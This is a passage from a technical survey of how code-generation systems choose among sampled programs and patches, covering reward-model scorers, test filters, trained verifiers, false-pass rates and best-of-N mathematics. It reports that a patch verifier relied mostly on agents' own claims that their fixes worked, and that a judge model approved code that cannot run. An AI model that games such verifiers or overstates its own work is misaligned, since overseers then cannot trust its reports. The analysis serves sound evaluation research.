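The researchers also looked at where the scorer had ranked the deleted programs. Programs with syntax errors ranked low, at 96.72 out of 128 on average, while programs that failed the tests averaged 65.29. The researchers take the 31-place difference as a sign that the scorer ranks the test failures too high.

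That comparison is misleading because the tests delete about nine in ten of the CodeContests programs. The average rank in a list of 128 is 64.5, and the average for any group that makes up most of the list must be close to that. Even a perfect scorer, which would put the 13 surviving programs first, would give the deleted ones an average rank of only 71. Only about 1% of programs have syntax errors, so their average rank can fall almost anywhere. The average of 65.29 does suggest weak ranking, since it is closer to the 64.5 of a random order than to 71, but the 31-place gap is little evidence of it. An appendix to the same paper gives quite different averages for the larger scorer, 113 for syntax errors and 83 to 89 for test failures, apparently because it combines several benchmarks on which far fewer programs fail.

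The effect on the final choice is better evidence. This table shows how often the chosen program was correct, with the choice made either by majority voting or by the larger scorer:

| Filter | Chosen by | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority | 2.55% | 84.21% | 66.36% |
| None | Scorer | 6.34% | 81.37% | 69.70% |
| Syntax check | Scorer | 6.58% | 82.37% | 70.92% |
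| First test | Majority | 15.72% | 87.62% | 76.07% |
| First test | Scorer | 16.86% | 85.98% | 77.04% |
| First ten tests | Majority | 17.12% | 92.46% | 86.06% |
| First ten tests | Scorer | 18.06% | 90.05% | 86.57% |

Checking syntax first barely helps, because the scorer already ranks programs with syntax errors low. On CodeContests, filtering with one test cuts the scorer's selection error from 69% to 19%, and filtering with ten tests cuts it to 13%. Filtering also saves time because it leaves fewer programs to score. With ten tests, the pipeline handled 65.80 programs per second, nearly three times as many as the scorer alone.

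Most of the gain comes from the tests. After filtering with ten tests, the scorer beats majority voting by 0.9 points on CodeContests and 0.5 on MBPP, but loses by 2.4 on HumanEval. The filter's tests come from the same set used to judge correctness, so every program it removes is wrong by the benchmark's standard. A user would need at least one equally reliable test. Programming contests usually provide one as a worked example in the problem statement.

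### CodeScaler against generated tests

When no trusted tests are available, a language model can write some. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests, then chooses the program that passes the most tests. With 16 programs and 16 tests per problem, this selection raised the pass rate of their 7-billion-parameter model on the contest benchmark LiveCodeBench from 31.2% for a single program to 42.7%.

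Wang and colleagues also work out when counting passes can be trusted. Let q be the share of generated tests that are right. They assume that a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one, so it passes a share q of all the tests. Suppose an incorrect program passes a share a of the right tests and a share b of the wrong ones. It then passes qa + (1 − q)b of all the tests, and the correct program comes out ahead on average if

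q(1 − a) > (1 − q)b.

If this holds and the tests are independent of one another, writing more of them makes the correct program more likely to win.

Suppose half the tests are right and an incorrect program passes 10% of the wrong ones. If it also passes 40% of the right ones, the right tests it fails make up 30% of all tests and the wrong tests it passes make up 5%, so the tests easily separate it from a correct program. If it is a near-miss that passes 90% of the right tests, both shares are 5%, and no number of tests will reliably put the correct program first. In one experiment with a larger model, incorrect programs passed 36.5% of the right tests and 9.1% of the wrong ones, but those are averages, and near-misses are harder to catch.

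Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with CURE on four benchmarks and describe the two methods as comparable in accuracy. The model trained with CURE wrote eight programs per problem, and for CURE it also wrote eight tests. On LiveCodeBench, choosing by CURE's tests gave a correct program for 43.63% of problems. In another of the paper's experiments with eight candidates, CodeScaler chose correctly for 41.29%. The top-1 error rates were therefore 56% and 59%, though they are directly comparable only if the candidate pools were the same. The general-purpose reward model from which CodeScaler's training started chose correctly for 37.7%. The paper gives no coverage figure for the comparison, so it is unknown how much of the remaining error better ranking could have avoided.

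CodeScaler's advantage over CURE is speed. It took 0.31 seconds per problem, while CURE took 3.20. CURE spent about two thirds of its time writing tests, so if tests already existed, running them would take 1.1 seconds per problem, and CodeScaler would be about three and a half times as fast instead of about ten.

These times also exclude the time needed to write the eight programs, which both methods require. If that took 3 seconds per problem, the user would wait 6.2 seconds with CURE and 3.3 with CodeScaler, less than a twofold difference. The tenfold speedup matters most to someone who already has the programs and wants to rank them.

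### Choosing among patches

For repairs to real software projects, each candidate is a patch that an agent produces after dozens of steps of reading files, editing code and running commands. This takes far more computation than writing a short function, so researchers usually sample fewer candidates. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) ran the model MiniMax-M2.7 three times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 75.47% of the tasks on average. Using the same model to pick one of the three attempts raised this to 75.85%. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 82.20%.

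The selection error is 1 − 75.85/82.20, or only 7.7%, which looks excellent next to the 69% on CodeContests. But choosing an attempt at random would have had a selection error of 8.2%, so the judge added almost nothing. The share of the possible gain that it recovered shows this better:

share recovered = (best-of-N − base pass rate) / (coverage − base pass rate).

With MiniMax-M2.7, the judge gained 0.38 of a possible 6.73 percentage points, or about 6%. The gain is two tasks out of 500, well within the variation between runs, and the three attempts plus the judging cost 3.5 times as much as one attempt. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge raised the result from 72.60% to 74.30%. A perfect choice would have given 80.60%, so the judge achieved 21% of the possible gain, at 4.2 times the cost.

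The judging method comes from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) and is meant to avoid the ties that occur when a judge gives whole-number scores. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, ordinary judging tied on 27% of comparisons. The method instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives a 15 a probability of 0.6 and a 16 a probability of 0.4, the attempt scores 15.4. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and with scores also averaged over several sets of criteria, the method ranked a successful attempt above a failed one for the same task about 78% of the time.

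A judge that ranks 78% of pairs correctly should have done much better on three attempts. If scores follow the bell curves used earlier for CodeScaler, such a judge would recover about half of the possible gain on tasks where one of the three attempts succeeds, and about 70% where two do. The results of Zou and colleagues imply a far less accurate judge. One likely reason for the difference is that Kwok and colleagues took their attempts from several agent systems, while three attempts by a single model tend to be similar and may stem from one misunderstanding. Another likely reason is that each model was judging its own work.

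Zou and colleagues propose checking an agent's actions during an attempt instead of choosing among finished attempts. A small model with 4 billion parameters scores each action before the agent takes it. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. To train the small model, the researchers replayed several possible actions from the same point in a task, recorded what happened, and had GPT-5.6 grade the actions.

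The method raised MiniMax-M2.7 from 75.47% to 77.20% at 1.09 times the cost of a single attempt, considering alternatives at only 3.4% of steps. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 72.60% to 74.27%. The method looks much more cost-effective than judging finished attempts, but the case for the special training is weaker, because the same small model without it brought MiniMax-M2.7 to 76.93% and results varied by about a point between runs. The researchers also chose the MiniMax cut-off scores on 202 of the 500 tasks they later reported on, which may inflate those results slightly. They used a single, untuned cut-off for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

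### A trained verifier for patches

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) recovered more of the possible gain with a trained verifier. Their agent, built on a 32-billion-parameter model, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt. With 26 attempts per task, at least one succeeded on 64.4% of tasks, so choosing a correct attempt whenever one existed would have added 30 points. They trained the verifier, a 14-billion-parameter model, to read the task, the patch and the record of the agent's work, and to answer YES or NO to whether the attempt was correct. Choosing the attempt with the highest probability of YES solved 42.8% of tasks.

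They also trained a second model to write tests for each task. They first set aside patches that broke more of the project's existing tests than others did, then used the new tests to choose among the rest. This solved 43.7% of the tasks. With either method, the result soon stopped improving as the number of attempts grew.

The two methods failed in different ways, so Jain and colleagues combined them. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Patches that pass the same number of tests tie, while the verifier's probabilities rarely do. The combined method keeps only the patches that the verifier rates highest, then adds each one's verifier score to the number of tests it passes. Because the verifier score lies between 0 and 1, it mostly breaks ties after the first cut. The combined method solved 51.0% of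 the tasks.

The table sets these results beside the MiniMax and DeepSeek ones and the checklist judge that Raghavendra and colleagues used on 16 attempts:

| Agent model (attempts) | Chosen by | One attempt | Chosen | Perfect choice | Selection error | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (3) | Itself as judge | 75.47% | 75.85% | 82.20% | 7.7% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (3) | Itself as judge | 72.60% | 74.30% | 80.60% | 7.8% | 21% |
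| R2E-Gym 32B (26) | Trained verifier | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% | 33.5% | 28% |
| R2E-Gym 32B (26) | Verifier and tests | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 20.8% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (16) | Checklist judge | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 56% |

These methods rank in nearly opposite orders by selection error and by share recovered. MiniMax's judge has the lowest selection error but recovers the smallest share, because most of MiniMax's attempts at a solvable task succeed anyway. The share recovered corrects for this, but it still depends on how many attempts there are and how similar they are, so the table doesn't show which method is best. A fair comparison would test every method on the same patches.

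Jain and colleagues also tested what their verifier relied on by training it on patches alone, without the record of the agent's work. The patches it chose then solved 37.6% of tasks instead of 42.8%, so most of its gain over a single attempt disappeared. When they examined an incorrect patch that the verifier had accepted, they found that the verifier gave most weight to passages where the agent said that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases. They conclude that the verifier relies on the agent's expressed confidence.

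The example fits that conclusion, but the drop to 37.6% has a second possible cause. The record also contains the output of the commands and tests that the agent ran, which is real evidence about the patch. Removing the whole record takes away useful evidence, such as a failed test run, along with any optimistic summary that could mislead the verifier.

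## False passes when a scorer accepts or rejects each program

Best-of-N always returns a program, even when every candidate is wrong. A developer who would rather return nothing than a faulty program can set a threshold and accept only programs that score above it. A yes-or-no judge or a set of tests also accepts or rejects programs, but without a threshold. Papers on the subject call anything that accepts or rejects candidates a *verifier*.

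Two rates describe the scorer's decisions. The *true-pass rate*, t, is the share of correct programs it accepts, and the *false-pass rate*, f, is the share of incorrect programs it accepts. Lowering the cut-off can raise either rate but never reduce it. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial, notes that the AUC compresses the whole ROC curve into a single number. A developer who has chosen a cut-off uses only one point on that curve.

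Finding a good cut-off takes labeled examples. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) sets the cut-off so that a chosen share of the incorrect samples in a calibration set is accepted, then measures t and f on other problems. Measuring on other problems is especially important for reward models, because their scores may not be on the same scale from one problem to the next.

### The share of accepted programs that are correct

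Suppose a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 checks 1,000 programs:

| Base pass rate | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% |

The last column is the verifier's *precision*. With a base pass rate of p, a random program is correct and accepted with probability tp, and incorrect and accepted with probability f(1 − p), so

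precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The verifier is equally accurate in both rows. On the hard problems, it passes only a tenth of the incorrect programs and nearly all of the correct ones, but it still passes more incorrect programs than correct ones because there are 19 incorrect programs for every correct one.

The same formula is easier to use as odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by t/f, which is 9 here, so odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19. Reaching 90% precision at a base pass rate of 5% would require t/f to be 171, so a verifier that accepts 90% of correct programs could accept only about 1 in 190 incorrect programs.

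### Three error rates that are easy to confuse

People often confuse the false-pass rate with the share of accepted programs that are incorrect, which is one minus precision. Both rows of the table have a false-pass rate of 10%, but the share of accepted programs that are incorrect is 10% in one row and 68% in the other.

The top-1 error differs from both of these because it depends only on the highest-scored program and needs no cut-off. In the earlier pool of eight, a cut-off just below sixth place gives a false-pass rate of 75%, although only half of the six programs it accepts are incorrect. The highest-scored program is correct, so this pool adds nothing to the top-1 error.

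### A ceiling that more samples cannot raise

Now suppose the developer samples N programs, submits a random one of those accepted, and submits nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Write a = tp for the chance that a sample is correct and accepted, and s = a + f(1 − p) for the chance that it is accepted at all. The verifier rejects all N samples with probability (1 − s)^N. Otherwise the submitted program is correct with probability a/s, which is the precision. The success rate is therefore

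success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

More samples bring the second factor closer to 1 but leave a/s alone, so success can never exceed the precision. With t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and p = 0.05, a is 0.045 and s is 0.14:

| Samples | Coverage | Verifier accepts something | Submitted program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% | 22.5% |
| 32 | 81% | 99% | 31.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% | 32.1% |

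With 100 samples the pool almost always contains a correct program, but the developer submits an incorrect one two times out of three.

The ceiling is the same for a developer who stops at the first accepted program. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, prove that reaching that program takes 1/s samples on average, here about seven. Halving both t and f doubles the number of samples needed but doesn't change the ceiling, because t/f stays the same. Rejecting correct programs mainly adds time, as long as the developer can keep sampling, while accepting incorrect ones limits accuracy.

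Mukherjee and colleagues also relate the remaining error to Youden's index, t − f, a common one-number summary of a yes/no classifier. The index alone can mislead. A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and one with t = 0.8 and f = 0 both have an index of 0.8, but at a base pass rate of 5%, the ceiling is 32% for the first and 100% for the second.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the success formula assuming that samples for the same problem are independent, and warns that duplicated answers could bias its predictions. Duplicates alone cause no bias if every sample is drawn separately from the same model with the same settings, because a program that the model often repeats counts more heavily in p, t and f. The formula can fail when a model revises its earlier attempts, or when the developer deletes repeated programs before choosing.

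### HumanEval's short tests as the filter

The ceiling argument, from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), is that sampling programs until one passes the tests works without limit only if the tests never pass an incorrect program. Some researchers had hoped that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one this way.

To measure the effect, they sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each of a range of models. They kept the programs that passed HumanEval's original short tests and ran them on the much larger HumanEval Plus suite, whose results they treated as correct. They did the same for MBPP and MBPP Plus with at least 50 samples per problem. They removed problems on which any program passed the larger suite but failed the short tests. This left 150 HumanEval problems and 321 MBPP problems, on which the short tests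 never rejected a correct program (t = 1).

One false pass occurred on a problem where the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A program generated by the model CodeGen-6B picked out the right numbers but converted each to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. It passed because the short tests contained only integers.

Programs that passed the short tests were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them, and the relationship was nearly linear. For several of the weaker models, no amount of sampling with this filter would match the rate at which GPT-4o solved the problems on its first try. Much of the effect came from problems with poor tests. The pattern was stronger on the 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems where more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

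These ceilings are least certain for the weakest models, because on some problems none of a model's samples passed the short tests, leaving no accepted programs to check. Command Light still had many such problems after 1,000 samples per problem. The comparison also assumes that HumanEval Plus catches every bug. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a competition program that passes a benchmark's full test suite but fails on a valid input. If HumanEval Plus misses bugs too, the true ceilings are lower.

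### When a false pass is worse than no answer

The success formula counts both a wrong submission and no submission as zero, so extra samples never reduce success. In practice, a hidden bug may do more damage than submitting nothing. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct submission a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty between 0 and 8, and stopped at the first program that passed the short tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted.

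The reason is that problems differ in difficulty. The easy ones tend to finish within an attempt or two, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where false passes are more likely. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of problem, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves an easy problem 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time, 58% of problems are easy, t is 1 and f is 0.25. Working through their equations gives:

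| Attempt | Unfinished problems that are easy | Attempt gives a correct program | Attempt gives a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 17% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| Third | 3% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, it is best to make none. The right limit depends on how harmful a false pass is, which Stroebl and colleagues did not measure for any real application. The limit also varied between models. The share of false passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no clear explanation.

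### Stronger models and the false-pass rate

Iyengar reanalyzed the HumanEval samples of Stroebl and colleagues and found that stronger models had higher false-pass rates, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and false-pass rate was 0.97. Iyengar describes this as a replication, although Stroebl and colleagues had reported that weaker models produce more false passes.

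Both findings can be true because they concern different rates. Iyengar measures the share of incorrect programs that pass the short tests, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are incorrect. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. Of 1,000 programs from the weak model, the 100 correct ones and about 14 of the 900 incorrect ones pass, so about 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. Of 1,000 programs from the strong model, the 900 correct ones and 31 of the 100 incorrect ones pass, so about 3% of the accepted programs are wrong. A likely reason for the strong model's higher f is that its few mistakes are mostly near-misses, which short tests often fail to catch.

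For reward models, Iyengar traces much of the effect to the cut-off. On math problems, 16 of 19 reward models accepted incorrect answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than those from Llama-3.1-8B with the same cut-off. When Iyengar set a separate cut-off for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers were accepted, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's errors more often, which is what chance would give. A developer who switches to a new code-writing model should therefore reset the cut-off, though this isn't possible with pass/fail tests, which have none.

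Other results limit how widely the ceiling applies. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests on the few tests that contestants can see and then on the full set. On most problems the visible tests accepted no incorrect program, so false passes impose no measurable ceiling on those problems. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which presents a benchmark for reviving old software, reports that 24 of 28 defects in its tests rejected good work and only two accepted bad work. Some of the tests demanded results that the prescribed method might be unable to reach. More sampling also cannot overcome tests that reject every correct solution, though Stroebl and colleagues had been unsure whether such tests occur in practice.

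### Averaging over problems

The success formula applies to one problem at a time, so a benchmark's expected result is the average of the formula over its problems. Putting average rates into the formula usually overestimates that result. Suppose half the problems have a base pass rate of 90% and half have 5%, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 throughout. The ceilings are 99% and 32%, which average to 65%, but the average base pass rate of 47.5% would give a ceiling of 89%. Pooling all accepted programs would also give a precision of 89%, because most of them come from the easy problems.

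True- and false-pass rates can also vary with difficulty. Iyengar studied eight language models that judged answers to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and calculated the gain from taking a majority vote of nine judge calls instead of using one. With 64 answers per question, the actual gain was 4.8 points. The predicted gain was 10.0 points using rates pooled across questions and 4.6 points using each question's own rates.

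More judge calls raise the ceiling only if they raise t/f, the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct answers to the rate for wrong ones. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct ones by 7%. On the math benchmark MATH-500, nine calls raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and the rate for correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, so t/f fell slightly. The success rate barely changed. A third of the wrong math answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so judges who accepted a wrong answer were rarely outvoted.

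### Submitting the highest-scored program instead

A developer who has the scores can ignore the cut-off and submit the highest-scored candidate. Iyengar's formula for the success rate of this method is equivalent to the earlier one for top-1 error. As the number of samples grows, this rate approaches the precision at the very top of the score range, whereas the success rate of submitting a random accepted program is the average precision above the cut-off.

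Picking the highest-scoring candidate works better than accepting or rejecting each one with some scorers but not others. Iyengar compared the two methods on the patches and verifier scores that Jain and colleagues released with R2E-Gym. With 16 attempts per task, taking the highest score solved 4.4 percentage points more tasks than the best of three cut-offs. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for judge verdicts. On GPQA, the same method was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

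### Planning a budget from a small trial

Iyengar used the formulas to build SPLIT, a program that decides how to spend a fixed budget. It chooses which models to sample, how many answers to draw, how many judge calls to make and where to set the cut-off. For the main experiment, Iyengar fitted it to labeled samples from a random half of the problems, usually 32 samples each, and scored its choices on the other half. The table gives the average loss in percentage points compared with the best choice in hindsight:

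| Problems and verifier | SPLIT | A fixed rule | Loss with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | Always use the strongest model | 12.35 |
| CodeContests, visible tests | 0.62 | Always use the strongest model | 0.94 |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | Nine judge calls per answer | 3.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified, patch verifier | 0.33 | Cut-off of 0.5 | 2.62 |

The 12-point difference in the first row is little evidence about code, because the smallest budgets didn't cover even one sample from the strongest model, so the rule submitted nothing. With real tests on CodeContests, the difference between SPLIT and the strongest model could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The last two rows also show the best of several versions of SPLIT. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that ignored how t and f vary together with a task's difficulty lost 2.36 points, hardly better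 than the fixed cut-off.

The SWE-bench result is still useful for choosing a cut-off. With a single attempt per task, a cut-off of 0.5 reduced the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches when there were no other attempts to use instead. SPLIT used no cut-off for one attempt, a lenient cut-off for two, and a stricter cut-off for four or more.

### A judge that approves code that cannot run

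A false-pass rate measured on one set of programs may not hold when the programs change. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) describes a case where most programs became unusable but the judge's score hardly changed.

Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 421 HumanEval and MBPP problems. One was the original model, and the other two were trained with reinforcement learning, one using test results as the reward and the other using the verdicts of a judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. In the first evaluation, fewer than 1% of each version's answers failed Python's syntax check. When Fetanat generated 128 new answers per problem from the released models, the failure rate stayed at 0.4% for the original model but was 63% and 67% for the trained models.

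Nearly all the broken answers had a bracket error, such as the extra closing bracket in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. Fetanat could not find the cause. A fault in saving or loading the trained models could have caused the errors, so this case is not evidence that training on a judge's verdicts damages code.

The same 72B model judged the new answers. Among answers from the model trained on its verdicts, it accepted 83.35% of those that parsed and 60.56% of those that did not. An answer that does not parse cannot run, so the second figure is the judge's false-pass rate for this kind of incorrect program. Two thirds of the answers did not parse, so they made up 59% of those the judge accepted.

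Fetanat also added one extra bracket to working and non-working answers from the original model. The judge accepted 84.1% of these answers before the change and still 60.2% afterward. It received a reference solution each time and had to reply with a single digit, without reasoning. It may have compared the general approach with the reference and missed the bracket.

The damage almost disappears from Pass@128, which here is the share of problems on which a check accepts at least one of 128 answers:

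| Model | Answers that parse | Judge accepts one | Judge accepts one that parses | One passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.60% | 97.15% | 97.15% | 44.18% |
| Trained on test results | 36.96% | 95.25% | 66.27% | 30.17% |
| Trained on judge verdicts | 33.10% | 96.44% | 66.51% | 28.27% |

A judge's Pass@128 corresponds to the factor 1 − (1 − s)^N in the success formula, which is the chance that the judge accepts at least one program. It approaches 100% with enough samples even if most accepted programs are wrong. The judge accepted 68% of the last model's answers. If that rate were the same on every problem, the judge would accept at least one of three answers 97% of the time. The judge's scores for the original and last models differed by 16.0 points with one attempt per problem, but by only 0.7 points with 128 attempts.

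Removing approvals of unparseable answers cut the last model's score from 96.44% to 66.51%. Most of that drop comes from 105 of the 421 problems, on which none of the 128 answers parsed. If the unparseable answers had been spread evenly across all the problems, each problem would have had about 42 answers that parsed, and the score would probably have been much higher.

The last column exaggerates how lenient the judge was overall. The MBPP prompts left out the function name that the tests call, so a correct program failed if its function had a different name. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers from the original model, the model's Pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. Combined with its HumanEval results, that would put the model at about 85% instead of 44%. The syntax results are unaffected because code with syntax errors fails whatever the function is called.

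A smaller judge, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, was better at rejecting the broken code. It accepted 30.4% of the last model's unparseable answers and 81.6% of the others, but its Pass@128 was still 84.8%. Adding the syntax check, which needs no tests and doesn't run the program, lowered that to 66.5%, the same as for the larger judge.

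## What happens to the top-scored program as more are sampled

Sampling more programs can lower the success rate of a developer who always submits the highest-scored one. If the developer instead submits a random accepted program, the success rate levels off at the verifier's precision.

As more programs are sampled, the top-scored one comes from further up the scorer's ranking. With four candidates, it is typically around the 84th percentile by score of all the programs the model might write for the problem. With 32 candidates it is around the 98th percentile, and with 256 around the 99.7th. Sampling more programs therefore tests the scorer on a smaller group of higher-scoring programs.

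### From score quantiles to best-of-N

Suppose a scorer ranks every program that a model might write for a problem. As before, u is the share of programs that score below a given one. Q(u) is the pass rate of programs at that point in the ranking, so Q(0.9) = 0.7 means that 70% of programs at the 90th percentile pass. Q stays flat at the base pass rate if the scores are random, and rises with u if the scorer is good.

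As in the earlier formula for top-1 error, each of the N candidates outscores all the others with probability u^(N − 1) if it sits at quantile u, so the winner's quantile has the density Nu^(N − 1). Multiplying this by the pass rate at each quantile and adding up gives

best-of-N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N − 1) du.

For the lowest-scored candidate, 1 − u takes the place of u:

worst-of-N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N (1 − u)^(N − 1) du.

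Both formulas assume that scores don't tie. They also hold for a whole benchmark if Q is the average over its problems. Gui and colleagues base their analysis of best-of-N on the integral with u^(N − 1), which they credit to earlier work.

### A dip in the top 2%

Suppose that Q(u) = u up to the 98th percentile, so a higher score means a better chance of passing. In the top 2%, however, the pass rate drops to 30%, perhaps because the scorer gives very high scores to one kind of polished but wrong program. The base pass rate is then 48.6%.

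With four candidates, the winner comes from the top 2% with probability 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. The integral splits into two parts:

best-of-4 = (4/5) × 0.98⁵ + 0.3 × (1 − 0.98⁴) = 0.723 + 0.023 = 74.6%.

With 256 candidates, the winner comes from the top 2% with probability 99.4%:

best-of-256 = (256/257) × 0.98²⁵⁷ + 0.3 × (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) = 0.006 + 0.298 = 30.4%.

The table compares this scorer with one that has Q(u) = u all the way up:

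| N | Best-of-N without the dip | Best-of-N with the dip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 78.6% |
| 32 | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 48.2% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 30.4% |

The scorer with the dip is most useful at N = 8, and by N = 64 it does slightly worse than a random choice. Yet its within-problem AUC is 0.807, compared with 0.833 for the scorer without the dip, a difference that few benchmarks could detect. Worst-of-N is the same for both scorers, 20.0% at N = 4 and 0.4% at N = 256, because the lowest-scored program almost never comes from the top of the ranking.

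The effect of adding one sample shows why the curve turns. A new candidate changes the result only if it scores highest, in which case the pass rate Q at its quantile replaces Q at the old winner's quantile. This change crosses a given quantile u if all N earlier candidates lie below u and the new one lies above it, which has probability u^N(1 − u). That probability is highest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of the 10th sample depends mostly on whether Q is still rising around the 90th percentile, and the effect of the 100th on whether it is still rising around the 99th.

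Gui and colleagues use this to prove that best-of-N performance can't change direction more times than Q does. If Q never falls, drawing more samples never makes performance worse. If Q rises and then falls, performance has at most one peak, so a developer can stop at the first N where another sample brings no gain.

### When more sampling helps, levels off or hurts

The shape of Q at the highest scores depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. A program with an extremely high score might be correct and overrated, or wrong and overrated by slightly more. The program is probably correct if the slightly larger error is much rarer than the smaller one. If the two errors are about equally rare, the score gives almost no evidence about which one occurred.

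To put this in symbols, suppose the score is R + ε, where R is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is a random error with density f. A correct program needs an error of s − 1 to reach the score s, and a wrong program needs an error of s. With a base pass rate of p,

odds that a program with score s is correct = p/(1 − p) × f(s − 1)/f(s).

The ratio f(s − 1)/f(s) behaves differently for three kinds of error:

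- *Gaussian errors* follow a bell curve. With standard deviation σ, the ratio is e^((2s − 1)/(2σ²)), which grows without limit.
- *Laplace errors* have a density that falls exponentially, as e^(−x/b). The ratio is e^(1/b) at every score above 1.
- *Heavy-tailed errors* have a density that falls more slowly than any exponential, for instance as 1/x³. The ratio is then (s/(s − 1))³, which approaches 1.

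With a base pass rate of 20%, σ = 1, b = 1 and a density that falls as 1/x³, the pass rates at high scores are:

| Errors | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 75% | 96% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Laplace | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Heavy-tailed | 46% | 33% | 26% | 20% |

More sampling keeps helping with Gaussian errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually hurts with heavy-tailed errors, where the top-scored program ends up no better than a random one. In general, if the rate at which the log of the error density, ln f, falls approaches λ for very large errors, the odds that the top-scored program is correct approach the base odds multiplied by e^λ. λ is infinite for Gaussian errors, 1/b for Laplace errors, and zero for heavy-tailed errors.

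Even the Gaussian case is expensive. With pass/fail labels, the top-1 error falls more slowly than any fixed power of 1/N.

The best N can be small when errors are heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues calculated it for Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed but less so as a setting called the degrees of freedom rises. With half the candidates correct, the best N was 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed the best N, although larger errors make the gain at that N smaller.

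Even if a scorer makes heavy-tailed errors on only a tiny share of programs, those programs eventually fill the top of the ranking as more are sampled. With a smaller share, the top-scored program still gets worse, but only after more samples.

### When wrong programs get noisier scores

The calculation so far assumes that the scorer's errors vary equally on correct and wrong programs. If they vary more on wrong ones, Gaussian errors can also do harm. Suppose half the candidates are correct, and correct programs score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A correct program still outscores a wrong one 67% of the time.

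Two thirds of programs that score 2 are correct, but the share falls to 45% at a score of 3, 14% at 4, and under 2% at 5. Wrong programs score lower on average, but their scores vary more, so many more of them get extreme scores. With enough samples, the top-scored program is almost certainly wrong, while a random choice would still be right half the time. This happens because the log odds that a program with score s is correct depend on the standard deviations through s², but on the difference in average scores only through s, so the standard deviations matter more at high scores.

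Gui and colleagues simulated this with programs whose true quality varied on a continuous scale and scorers that made larger errors on worse programs. They tried six levels of correlation between score and quality. At four of them, the quality of the top-scored program peaked and then clearly declined before the number of samples reached 512. One of these four scorers ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

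The simulations support the mathematics, but they can't show which kind of error real reward models make. Identifying the tail of the error distribution takes many scored candidates per problem. Gui and colleagues had only 32 per problem in their real data and didn't attempt it.

### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

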